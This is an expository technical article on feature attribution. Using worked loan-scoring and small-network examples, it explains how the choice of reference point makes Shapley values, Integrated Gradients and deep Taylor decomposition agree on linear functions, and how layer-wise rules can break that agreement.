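# Reference points in feature attribution: when Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and Deep Taylor decomposition agree

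## What an attribution is and where the reference point enters

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of numbers, called features (the income and age of a loan applicant, or the brightness of each pixel in an image), and returns one number, such as a credit score or the probability of a disease. An attribution method divides that output among the features, and each feature's share is called its attribution.

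People use attributions to check or justify what a model does. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives the example of a lender that wants to know how much each feature influenced the decision on one applicant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applies attribution to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The attributions for one photograph fell mostly on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, which a specialist can check.

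Three of the best-known attribution methods are Shapley values, which come from game theory; Integrated Gradients (IG), which adds up slopes along a line; and deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), which works backwards through the layers of a neural network. Their calculations differ, but they give the same answer on a linear function if they measure from the same starting point, called the reference point or baseline. Researchers disagree about what the reference point should be and how much of the difference between methods it accounts for.

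### One score, two features

Take a lender that scores applicants on two features: $x_1$, yearly income in tens of thousands, and $x_2$, years in the current job. The score is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2 + 5.$$

An applicant with an income of 40,000 and three years in the job has the input $x = (4, 3)$ and scores 8 + 3 + 5 = 16. How much did income contribute?

Multiplying the coefficient by the value gives income a contribution of 8. This is the difference between this applicant's score and the score of someone with the same job history but no income, and the lender may never have had such an applicant. If the typical applicant earns 50,000, then compared with that person, this applicant loses 2 points because of income. Both calculations are correct and use the same model and applicant. Income's contribution changes from 8 to −2 only because the applicant is compared with a different person.

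Measuring a feature from zero is a choice of reference point, because the location of zero can depend on the units. Sundararajan and Najmi mention a model with temperature as a feature, whose attribution should not depend on whether the temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose the model's output equals the temperature in Celsius, and the day is at 20 °C, or 68 °F. In Celsius, coefficient times value gives 20. In Fahrenheit, the same model has a coefficient of 5/9, and coefficient times value gives about 37.8. The results differ because each calculation implicitly compares the day's temperature with zero on its own scale, and 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures. If the analyst uses the freezing point of water as the reference point, both scales give 20.

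Sundararajan and colleagues trace the need for a reference to how people assign blame. When people blame a cause, they consider, at least implicitly, what would have happened without it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state more generally, in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every method whose attributions add up to a prediction relies on a reference, whether or not its user chooses one explicitly.

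### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient, which is the list of slopes $\partial f / \partial x_i$ of the model at the input, does not need a second point. For the lender's score it is (2, 1) for every applicant. It gives the rate at which the score would change if income or job tenure rose slightly. This is sensitivity, which differs from contribution because either can be zero when the other is not. If the applicant and the reference applicant earn the same amount, income contributes nothing to the difference between their scores, although the slope is still 2.

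The opposite case, a contribution without sensitivity, is common in neural networks because their functions have flat stretches. Many networks consist of units that compute $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which is flat for negative $z$. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, but the output is 1, compared with 0 at $x = 0$. Since $x$ is the only feature, it must have made the difference.

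Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, treat sensitivity analysis as a limiting case in which the reference is right next to the input. They take a tiny step from $x$, scaled by $\delta$, in the direction in which the output falls fastest. Each feature's attribution is then $\delta (\partial f / \partial x_i)^2$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the lender's applicant moves from (4, 3) to (3.98, 2.99), and the attributions are 0.04 for income and 0.01 for job tenure. The other 15.95 points are the score at the reference and are not attributed to either feature. The 4 to 1 ratio reflects the slopes, but the two attributions do not explain the score of 16.

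### Properties of attribution methods

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input whose prediction needs explaining and $x'$ for the reference point. The attribution of feature $i$ is $\phi_i$. (Some papers use $x'$ differently. In Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, it is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features are present.)

A method satisfies completeness if its attributions add up to the whole difference between the two outputs:

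$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

In the lender's case, the reference (0, 0) scores 5, and the contributions 8 and 3 add up to 16 − 5. With the reference (5, 2), an applicant who earns 50,000 and has two years in the job, the reference score is 17, and the contributions −2 and 1 add up to 16 − 17. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee have a version called local accuracy. Montavon and colleagues use "conservation" to mean that the attributions add up to $f(x)$ itself, which is the same condition when the output at the reference is zero.

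Completeness alone is a weak requirement. Montavon and colleagues point out that a method could satisfy it by giving every pixel an equal share of the output, or by giving the whole output to the first pixel. The dummy property rules out both. It requires $\phi_i$ to be zero if changing feature $i$ never changes the output of $f$, whatever the values of the other features. An applicant's shoe size does not occur in the lender's formula, so it should receive an attribution of zero. Shoe size may well be correlated with income among real applicants, but it is still a dummy feature because the property depends only on the function.

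The word "linear" has two uses here that are easy to confuse. Linearity is a property of a method: when a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) gives ensembles as the case where one would want this. If a lender averages the scores of two models, the attributions should average as well. A linear function, by contrast, is a kind of model, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

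$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b.$$

The lender's score has weights 2 and 1 and a constant of 5. The constant appears in both $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, so it cancels in $f(x) - f(x')$. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to this difference, so there is no part of the constant to divide among the features.

### Baseline Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. One of his examples has a landlord who owns a cornfield and landless peasants. To put numbers on it, suppose one peasant on the field produces a crop worth 60, two produce 90, and land or labour alone produces nothing. The landlord and the two peasants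 arrive in random order. The landlord adds 0 if he arrives first, 60 if second and 90 if last, so his value is the average, 50. The peasants are alike, so they split the other 40 equally and get 20 each.

In the application to models, features replace the players and the output replaces the crop. This much is easy. The difficulty is that a peasant can stay at home, whereas a model with two inputs needs two numbers before it can produce anything. Something has to fill the gap. The rule that says what the model outputs when only the features in a set $S$ count as present is the value function, $v(S)$. For the baseline Shapley value, as Sundararajan and Najmi define it, absent features take their values from one fixed reference point:

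$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}),$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The attribution is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ switches from its reference value to its actual value after the features in $S$ have switched. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

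With two features there are only two orderings. Suppose the lender adds a term for the combination of income and tenure, so that the score becomes $2x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2 + 5$. The applicant at (4, 3) now scores 28 and the reference applicant at (5, 2) scores 27. The calculation also needs the scores of two mixtures of these applicants, which are 23 for (4, 2) and 33 for (5, 3).

| Order of switching | Income adds | Tenure adds |
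|---|---|---|
| Income first | 23 − 27 = −4 | 28 − 23 = 5 |
| Tenure first | 28 − 33 = −5 | 33 − 27 = 6 |
| Average | −4.5 | 5.5 |

The averages add up to 1, which is 28 − 27. Completeness always holds because every ordering switches all the features from $x'$ to $x$, so the changes along the way add up to the difference between the two outputs. The dummy property holds too, because switching a dummy feature never changes the output. However, the number of mixtures doubles with each additional feature. Sarpong and Commey regard an exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so in practice analysts often average over a sample of orderings.

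The reference point in this method is the source of the fill-in values. Software that computes Shapley values may supply a default, in which case a user who never sets a reference point is still comparing the input with one.

### Integrated Gradients

Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. In the cornfield example, the land and labour would be divided among a great many small owners who arrive in random order. When a fraction $t$ of them has arrived, they have brought very nearly a fraction $t$ of the land and the same fraction of the labour. A newcomer's marginal worth therefore depends only on how production responds at points on the straight line from no land and no labour to the full amounts of both. Adding up these responses along the line gives the value, and Shapley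 gives the explicit formula in his 1967 paper.

Sundararajan and colleagues carried this over to neural networks in 2017 and named the result Integrated Gradients. The line now runs from the reference point to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point in the large bracket moves from $x'$ to $x$. The integral is the average slope in the direction of feature $i$ along this path, and the factor in front is the change in that feature. For the function with the flat stretch, with $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1. This equals the whole change in output, even though the gradient at the input is 0.

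Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus for functions that are continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. This includes ReLU networks but not ensembles of decision trees, whose output moves in jumps. A dummy feature receives zero because its slope is zero at every point of the line. Other paths between the same two points would also satisfy completeness but could give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike when their values match in both the input and the reference.

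On a computer, the integral becomes a sum over points along the line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The paper advises developers to check that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

Here the reference point $x'$ is the start of a straight path. Moving $x'$ moves every point on the path except the last, so the method averages the model's slopes at different points.

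### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues start from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value and slopes at that point. Their functions are never negative, and an output of zero means that the object the model looks for is absent. They choose a root point $\tilde{x}$, where $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, and write

$$f(x) = 0 + \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \varepsilon.$$

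Each term of the sum is the attribution of one feature, which they call its relevance. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is everything that the slopes at the root do not capture. It is not assigned to any feature, so completeness holds only when it is zero. They consider a root point good if it removes the object and otherwise stays as close to the input as possible. In their illustration, the input is a photograph of a building among trees, and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred.

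Finding such a point for a whole network can take a lot of computation, and the remainder can be large. DTD therefore applies the expansion to one small piece of the network at a time. It divides the output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on until it reaches the features.

A network with two units is enough to follow the steps. Let the output be the sum of

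$$a = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 4) \quad \text{and} \quad c = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + 2x_2),$$

and let the input be (3, 2). Then $a = 4$, $c = 1$ and the output is 5. The first expansion is of the sum $a + c$. Neither unit can be negative, so the only available root is the point where both are zero, and each unit's relevance is its own activation, 4 and 1.

The next step is to choose a root point among the inputs for each unit. Montavon and colleagues first consider the nearest one. The slope at the root is taken from the active side of the kink. For $a$ the nearest root is (1.4, 1.2), and the expansion gives 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 to the first feature and 0.8 to the second. For $c$ it is (3.2, 1.6), and the shares are 0.2 and 0.8. The first feature therefore receives 3.4 and the second 1.6, for a total of 5. Because the two root points differ, this calculation has no single $x'$ for the whole network.

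A user of DTD would probably not see either root point, because taking the nearest root is equivalent to splitting each unit's relevance in proportion to the squares of its weights, and software can apply that rule without calculating a root. When the inputs cannot be negative, Montavon and colleagues instead look for a root on a line segment that stays within the permitted inputs, which gives a rule that uses only the positive weights. In the example, the roots are then (1.5, 1) for $a$ and (3, 1.5) for $c$, and the attributions become 3 and 2, so choosing a rule also means choosing root points. In deeper networks, a unit's relevance is not a known function of the layer below, so Montavon and colleagues substitute an approximate function, called a relevance model, before taking the Taylor expansion.

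### Related methods

Four related methods recur in the literature. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at $x$ by the feature values, just as the first answer to the lender's question multiplied the coefficients by them. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network under rules that keep the total constant from layer to layer. Montavon and colleagues wanted to give the rules of this older method a theoretical basis. DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it distributes the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at a reference that the user chooses. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, uses Shapley values. Its value function is the model's expected output given the features in $S$, so an average over many possible inputs replaces a single reference point.

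## Why the methods agree on a linear function

The lender's original score, $2x_1 + x_2 + 5$, has no term that combines income and tenure. When the applicant's income switches from its reference value of 5 to its actual value of 4, the score therefore falls by 2, whether or not tenure has already switched. With the extra term, the two orderings gave −4 and −5. Here both give −2, so their average, the Shapley value, is also −2. In every linear function, the order of switching doesn't affect a feature's contribution, which is why methods with such different calculations arrive at the same attributions.

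### One formula for three methods

Let $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. In the baseline Shapley value, feature $i$ switches from $x'_i$ to $x_i$ after the features in some set $S$ have switched. The terms of the other features are the same before and after this switch, and so is the constant. They cancel, which leaves

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = w_i x_i - w_i x'_i = w_i (x_i - x'_i).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $S$. The fractions in the Shapley formula are probabilities that add up to 1, so the average over all orderings is this same number:

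$$\phi_i = w_i (x_i - x'_i).$$

Integrated Gradients multiplies the change in each feature by the average slope along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. A linear function has slope $w_i$ in the direction of feature $i$ at every point, so the attribution is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. A curved path between the same two points would give the same result, because the slope is constant.

A first-order Taylor expansion around $x'$ is

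$$f(x) = f(x') + \sum_i w_i (x_i - x'_i).$$

A linear function is its own first-order approximation, so its Taylor expansion around $x'$ has no remainder. The first-order terms are again the same attributions. This expansion is a single step of DTD, applied to the whole function. DTD normally involves finding an $x'$ at which $f$ is zero, but on a linear function the expansion is exact around any point.

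The agreement also follows from the methods' properties, regardless of how they calculate attributions. Suppose a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy property, and uses the same $x'$ for every model. By linearity, its attributions for $f$ are the sum of its attributions for the models $w_1 x_1$, $w_2 x_2$ and so on, plus those for the constant. The model $w_i x_i$ ignores every feature except $i$, so the other features receive zero, and completeness gives feature $i$ the whole difference $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Every feature is a dummy in the constant model and receives zero there, so the method must give the common formula. A method that gives a different answer on a linear function must therefore lack one of the three properties or change its reference from model to model, and DTD can do both.

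Analysts often compare an input with a whole dataset instead of a single point. For a linear function, this gives the same attributions as comparing it with the dataset's average. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000. Income contributes −2 when the reference applicant earns 50,000 and −6 when the reference applicant earns 70,000. The average is −4, which is also the contribution against a single applicant who earns 60,000. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) states the general result for SHAP as a lemma: the attribution of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ is the feature's mean. The lemma holds only if the values that replace absent features do not depend on which features are present. The paper also notes that a feature's attribution then does not depend on the values of the other features. In the lender's linear score, an income of 40,000 contributes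 the same amount whether the applicant has three years in the job or thirty.

### Published versions of the result

Several groups have proved versions of this agreement, each for a different list of methods. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that five methods all give $w_i x_i$ for a linear function, even one with a constant term, when the reference is zero. The methods are gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, a common version of LRP, and occlusion, which sets one feature to zero and records how far the output falls. DeepLIFT and LRP give this result because, without nonlinear units, both reduce to multiplying weights through the network, which is also how a computer calculates the gradient.

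Their proposition relates this agreement to a property called Sensitivity-$n$. A method satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ features, their attributions add up to the drop in output when all $n$ are set to zero. When $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero reference. On a linear function the property holds for every $n$, because setting several features to zero lowers the output by the sum of their terms.

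The proposition adds that all five methods satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ *only if* the model behaves linearly. This claim is slightly too strong. For the nonlinear function $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, all five methods give each feature its own term, and these attributions satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$. Ancona and colleagues' argument does hold when features interact. If the effect of removing two features together differs from the sum of the effects of removing each alone, no pair of attributions can match both the separate removals and the joint one.

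The methods also agreed in practice on a shallow network trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It used the 5,000 most frequent words and had an accuracy of 87.3%. For various values of $n$, the researchers drew 100 random sets of $n$ features from each review and correlated the sum of each set's attributions with the change in output when the set was removed. The correlation was at its maximum for almost every $n$, and all the methods gave equivalent results. They concluded that the network was close to linear, with each word contributing independently of its context. A model with nonlinear units can therefore still behave like a weighted sum on its input data.

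Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) showed in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* that occlusion, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all produce exact Shapley values on a linear model with a zero reference. This saves a lot of computation, because each feature needs only one multiplication.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) considers linear functions without a constant, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, and shows that occlusion with zeros, the Taylor expansion at zero and Shapley values with absent features set to zero all give $w_i x_i$. Integrated Gradients and LRP-0, the basic rule of LRP, give the same result. Omitting the constant ensures that $f(0) = 0$, so the zero vector is a root point in the sense of DTD, which it would not be with a nonzero constant.

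The identity is now familiar enough that *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses it on a linear classifier to check its code. The proofs by Ancona's and Samek's groups, however, always set the reference to zero, so the formula reduces to $w_i x_i$ and no longer shows the reference point.

### The root points of deep Taylor decomposition

A linear function of several features has infinitely many roots. With two features they form a line, and with three a plane. Montavon and colleagues derive all their rules for choosing among them from one construction. Start at $x$, where $f(x) > 0$, and move in a straight line along some direction $v$ until the function reaches zero. After a step of size $t$ the point is $x - tv$, and the function has fallen by $t\,(w \cdot v)$. It reaches zero when

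$$t = \frac{f(x)}{w \cdot v}.$$

The root point is then $\tilde{x} = x - tv$, and feature $i$ has changed by $t v_i$ on the way. Putting this change into the common formula gives

$$\phi_i = w_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = \frac{w_i v_i}{w \cdot v}\, f(x).$$

The attributions add up to $f(x)$ because the fractions add up to 1. The construction fails only for directions with $w \cdot v = 0$, along which the function is constant. Montavon and colleagues apply it to single ReLU units, and it works there because an active unit is linear until its output reaches zero.

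Each rule is a choice of $v$:

| Rule | Direction $v_i$ | Attribution of feature $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest root | $w_i$ | $f(x)\, w_i^2 / \sum_k w_k^2$ |
| Root towards the origin | $x_i$ | $f(x)\, w_i x_i / \sum_k w_k x_k$ |
| Positive weights | $x_i$ if $w_i > 0$, otherwise 0 | $f(x)\, w_i^+ x_i / \sum_k w_k^+ x_k$ |

Here $w_i^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The nearest root lies in the direction $w$ because the shortest path from a point to a line or plane is perpendicular to it, and $w$ is perpendicular to the set of roots. The shares $w_i^2 / \sum_k w_k^2$ do not depend on $x$, so two inputs with the same output receive the same attributions under this rule, however much their features differ.

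The positive-weight rule lowers the features that raise the output and leaves the others unchanged. For pixels, which have a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $h_i$, Montavon and colleagues instead move each value towards $l_i$ if its weight is positive and towards $h_i$ if its weight is negative. This path leads towards the image that gives the unit's lowest output, and the root point is the point on it where the output reaches zero.

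They compared these choices of root points on the same network, which had one hidden layer and had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. With nearest roots, the attributions were blurred and not perfectly aligned with the digits. With the rule for bounded pixels, they were still blurred but aligned well.

The choice of direction also determines whether attributions can be negative. Montavon and colleagues want to avoid negative relevance because they assume that no pixel is evidence against the object. A direction in which $w_i v_i$ is never negative guarantees this, and the nearest-root, positive-weight and bounded-pixel rules all have such directions. Take $g(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ at (2, 1), where the output is 4. From a reference of zero, the attributions are (6, −2), so the second feature lowers the output. The positive-weight rule changes only the first feature,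 from 2 to 2/3, so the second receives nothing and the attributions are (4, 0). The nearest-root rule gives the second feature a positive share, 1.23, because its root point has a higher value of $x_2$ than the input. Ancona and colleagues left DTD out of their comparison because it assumes that there is no negative evidence, but on a linear function that assumption affects the attributions only through the choice of root point.

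### When the zero vector is not a root

A linear function equals $b$ at $x = 0$, so the origin is a root only if $b = 0$. In that case the walk from $x$ towards the origin ends at the origin, the factor $f(x) / \sum_k w_k x_k$ is 1, and the rule gives $w_i x_i$, as the other methods do.

The walk towards the origin reaches a root before the origin if the constant is negative, and beyond it if the constant is positive. The lender's score has a constant of 5 and an output of 16 at (4, 3), so the walk has to continue past the origin to about (−1.8, −1.4). That point represents an impossible applicant, with a negative income and a negative number of years in the job. The attributions of 11.6 and 4.4 add up to 16, but they are measured relative to that impossible applicant.

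Montavon and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the constant of every unit to be zero or negative. The output of $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$ is then zero at the origin, so the segment from $x$ to the origin must contain a root. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that the origin is not a valid root point when the constant is negative, because the unit's slopes are zero there. An expansion of $\text{ReLU}(3x_1 + 2x_2 - 4)$ around the origin attributes nothing to either feature, although the output at (2, 1) is 4. The rule avoids this problem by stopping at the first root on the segment, where the unit switches off, and taking the slopes from the active side.

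### One prediction and four references

The function $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - 4$ shows how much the reference alone can change an explanation. At the input (2, 1), its output is 4. The table applies $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ at this input with four references.

| Reference point | Output at the reference | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, (0, 0) | −4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
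| Another input, (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Nearest root, (1.08, 0.38) | 0 | 2.77 | 1.23 | 4 |
| Root towards the origin, (1, 0.5) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Every row satisfies completeness because the attributions sum to 4 minus the output at the reference. Within a row, baseline Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and the Taylor expansion give the same attributions. With the reference (1, 2), for example, the Shapley calculation uses the outputs of the mixtures (2, 2) and (1, 1), which are 6 and 1. Switching $x_1$ first adds 6 − 3 = 3, and switching it second adds 4 − 1 = 3, so its Shapley value is 3. Integrated Gradients multiplies the constant slopes 3 and 2 by the changes 1 and −1, which gives 3 and −2. Both weights and both features are positive, so the positive-weight rule gives the same result as the root towards the origin.

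Integrated Gradients and DTD agree on this model when they use the same reference point. Integrated Gradients from zero gives (6, 2), while DTD with the nearest root, (1.08, 0.38), gives (2.77, 1.23). Integrated Gradients from that root also gives (2.77, 1.23).

The rows with attributions (6, 2) and (3, 1) have the same ratio between the two features, because both reference points lie on the line through the input and the origin. Software that scales attributions before displaying them as colours would draw the same picture for both. The version of LRP that Ancona and colleagues analyse treats the constant as another contributor, so the constant receives −4 and the features receive 6 and 2, the same as with the zero reference. These add up to the output of 4.

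Unlike the other two references, the root points also move with the input. Suppose that $x_2$ rises from 1 to 2 while $x_1$ stays at 2, which raises the output to 6. With a fixed reference, the attribution of $x_1$ stays the same, since neither $x_1$ nor its reference value has changed. With the nearest root, the attribution of $x_1$ rises from 2.77 to 4.15, because the root is now further from the input and has a lower value of $x_1$. The common formula still holds for each input, but comparing the two explanations means comparing differences from different reference points.

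With a fixed reference, comparisons between inputs are much safer. If $x$ and $y$ are two inputs, their attributions for feature $i$ differ by

$$w_i(x_i - x'_i) - w_i(y_i - x'_i) = w_i(x_i - y_i),$$

and the reference cancels. Two loan applicants whose incomes differ by 10,000 receive attributions for income that differ by 2, whichever reference applicant the lender has chosen. Changing the reference raises or lowers everyone's attribution for income by the same amount.

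### Any attribution is possible

The four references are not special. Suppose that no weight is zero, and let $a = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$ be any list of numbers at all. Set

$$x'_i = x_i - \frac{a_i}{w_i}.$$

Then $w_i(x_i - x'_i) = w_i \cdot a_i / w_i = a_i$ for every feature. Any list of attributions is therefore correct for some reference point, and all three methods produce that list with that reference point. If a weight is zero, its feature's attribution is zero for every reference point, but the other features' attributions can still take any values.

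Requiring the reference to be a root point only adds the condition that the attributions sum to $f(x)$, which fixes one number and leaves the other $d - 1$ free. For $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - 4$ at (2, 1), the attributions (100, −96) sum to 4, and the formula gives the reference (−31.3, 49), where the output is zero.

Restricting references to plausible inputs excludes one this far from the input and rules out extreme attributions. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have to lie between 0 and 5, the attribution of $x_1$ can only range from −9 to 6 and that of $x_2$ from −8 to 2. But the sign of either attribution still depends on the reference. The restriction can settle the sign only for a feature whose value is at the end of its range. Even a choice between two ordinary references can change an explanation completely. If we compare the lender's applicant at (4, 3) with an applicant who has the same income and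 one year in the job, the whole difference of 2 points comes from tenure. If we compare the same applicant with one who earns 20,000 and has the same tenure, the whole difference of 4 points comes from income.

It is difficult to speak of "the" attribution of a feature, even for a linear function, because an attribution depends on both the input being explained and the reference point it is compared with. The function's weights and constant describe it completely, but they don't determine the input or the reference point. Once both are fixed, the three methods give the same attributions. Someone who knows the weights, the input and the attributions can also work out which reference point the analyst used.

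Explaining a linear model by its coefficients also depends on a reference point. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) examines this explanation by assigning attributions to very simple functions and extending them to other models by linearity. For a linear model without a constant, one choice of these initial attributions gives $w_j$ and another gives $w_j x_j$. Both fit the common formula. The attribution $w_j x_j$ corresponds to a reference of zero, and $w_j$ corresponds to a reference one unit below the input in every feature. The second reference depends on the units of measurement, since one unit of income may mean one dollar or ten thousand.

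The two answers can rank features in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a person's capital in ten years, $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts in two investments. The person puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The second has the larger coefficient, since it returns almost ten times as much per dollar, but measured from zero the first contributes 105,000 dollars and the second 10,000. Neither ranking is wrong, because the coefficients measure sensitivity and the products measure contribution. Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients a local attribution and the products a global one, while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* uses the two words the other way round.

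### A linear function in layers

So far DTD has expanded the whole function in one step. It was designed to work layer by layer, and this can break the agreement even if every layer is linear. Take a network with two hidden units and no ReLU:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad f = h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1.$$

The contributions of $x_2$ cancel, so the output does not depend on it. At (2, 1) the hidden units are 3 and 1, and the output is 4. The common formula gives $x_2$ an attribution of zero for every reference point.

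Applying the nearest-root rule at each layer assigns 2 to each of $h_1$ and $h_2$, because the output sums them with equal weights. The weights of $h_1$ are 1 and 1, and those of $h_2$ are 1 and −1. Their squares are all 1, so each unit passes half of its share to $x_1$ and half to $x_2$, giving attributions of (2, 2). The feature $x_2$ receives half of the credit even though it has no influence on the output, which violates the dummy property.

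The result is the same with zero as the root for the hidden layer, which Montavon and colleagues use when hidden units cannot be negative. The units then receive their own values, 3 and 1, as relevance. The nearest root of $h_1$ is (0.5, −0.5), which gives 1.5 to each feature, and the nearest root of $h_2$ is (1.5, 1.5), which gives 0.5 to each. The total is again (2, 2). The problem comes from the units' different reference points, not from approximation error, since every expansion is exact. For $h_1$, the second feature has risen from −0.5 to 1, and for $h_2$ it has fallen from 1.5 to 1. Both changes raise the unit concerned, so their contributions add up instead of cancelling.

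The general condition is easy to state. Let $u_j$ be the weight of hidden unit $j$ in the output and $U_{ji}$ the weight of feature $i$ in that unit. The overall weight of the feature is $w_i = \sum_j u_j U_{ji}$. If every unit has its own reference point $x'^{(j)}$, the attribution is

$$\phi_i = \sum_j u_j U_{ji}\,\bigl(x_i - x'^{(j)}_i\bigr).$$

If all units share one reference, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ comes out of the sum, leaving $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. This factor varies between terms when units have different references, so $\phi_i$ can be far from zero even when $w_i$ is zero.

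A layered calculation therefore agrees with the common formula if it passes one reference input forward through the network and uses the resulting values at each layer, as DeepLIFT does. With the reference (0, 2), the hidden units have reference values of 2 and −2, so they contribute 1 and 3 to the difference in output. Divided between $x_1$ and $x_2$, the contribution of $h_1$ gives 2 and −1, and that of $h_2$ gives 2 and 1. The total attributions are (4, 0), matching the direct calculation with $2(x_1 - x'_1)$. Sixt and Landgraf similarly prove that the whole recursive procedure of DTD reduces to the gradient multiplied by $x - \tilde{x}$ if the root points stay the same when the input to a layer changes slightly.

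LRP-0 also gives (4, 0) in this example. It divides each hidden unit's points in proportion to weight times value, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 2 and 1 of the 3 points of $h_1$, and 2 and −1 of the single point of $h_2$. The contributions of $x_2$ cancel because LRP-0 keeps the signs. The positive-weight rule divides $h_1$ the same way but gives the whole point of $h_2$ to $x_1$, so the total is (3, 1).

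| Calculation at (2, 1) | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole function at once | 4 | 0 |
| LRP-0, layer by layer | 4 | 0 |
| Positive weights, layer by layer | 3 | 1 |
| Nearest roots, layer by layer | 2 | 2 |

The first row holds for the nearest root and for the root towards the origin, which both have $x_1 = 0$.

Changing one parameter, $\gamma$, can move the result between two of these rows. Samek and colleagues describe a rule called LRP-$\gamma$, which multiplies positive weights by $1 + \gamma$ before dividing the relevance, and show that it corresponds to a choice of root point in DTD. With $\gamma = 0$ it is LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the positive-weight rule. In the example, $x_2$ receives $2\gamma / (1 + 2\gamma)$, which is 0 for $\gamma = 0$, 0.67 for $\gamma = 1$ and close to 1 for large $\gamma$, although the function is always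 $2x_1$. In their overview of which methods fit which theory, Samek and colleagues put the ticks linking linear models to DTD in brackets, but not those for Shapley values and the plain Taylor expansion. The layered example is a reason to qualify the link to DTD.

The attributions can also change when the network's weights change but its function stays the same. With $h_1 = x_1 + 3x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - 3x_2$, the output is still $2x_1$. The squared weights are now 1 and 9, so the nearest-root rule gives (0.4, 3.6), assigning 90% of the total to $x_2$, which has no effect on the output. Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be the same for any two networks that compute the same function, a property they call implementation invariance. Baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have this property because they use only the function's outputs and gradients, respectively.

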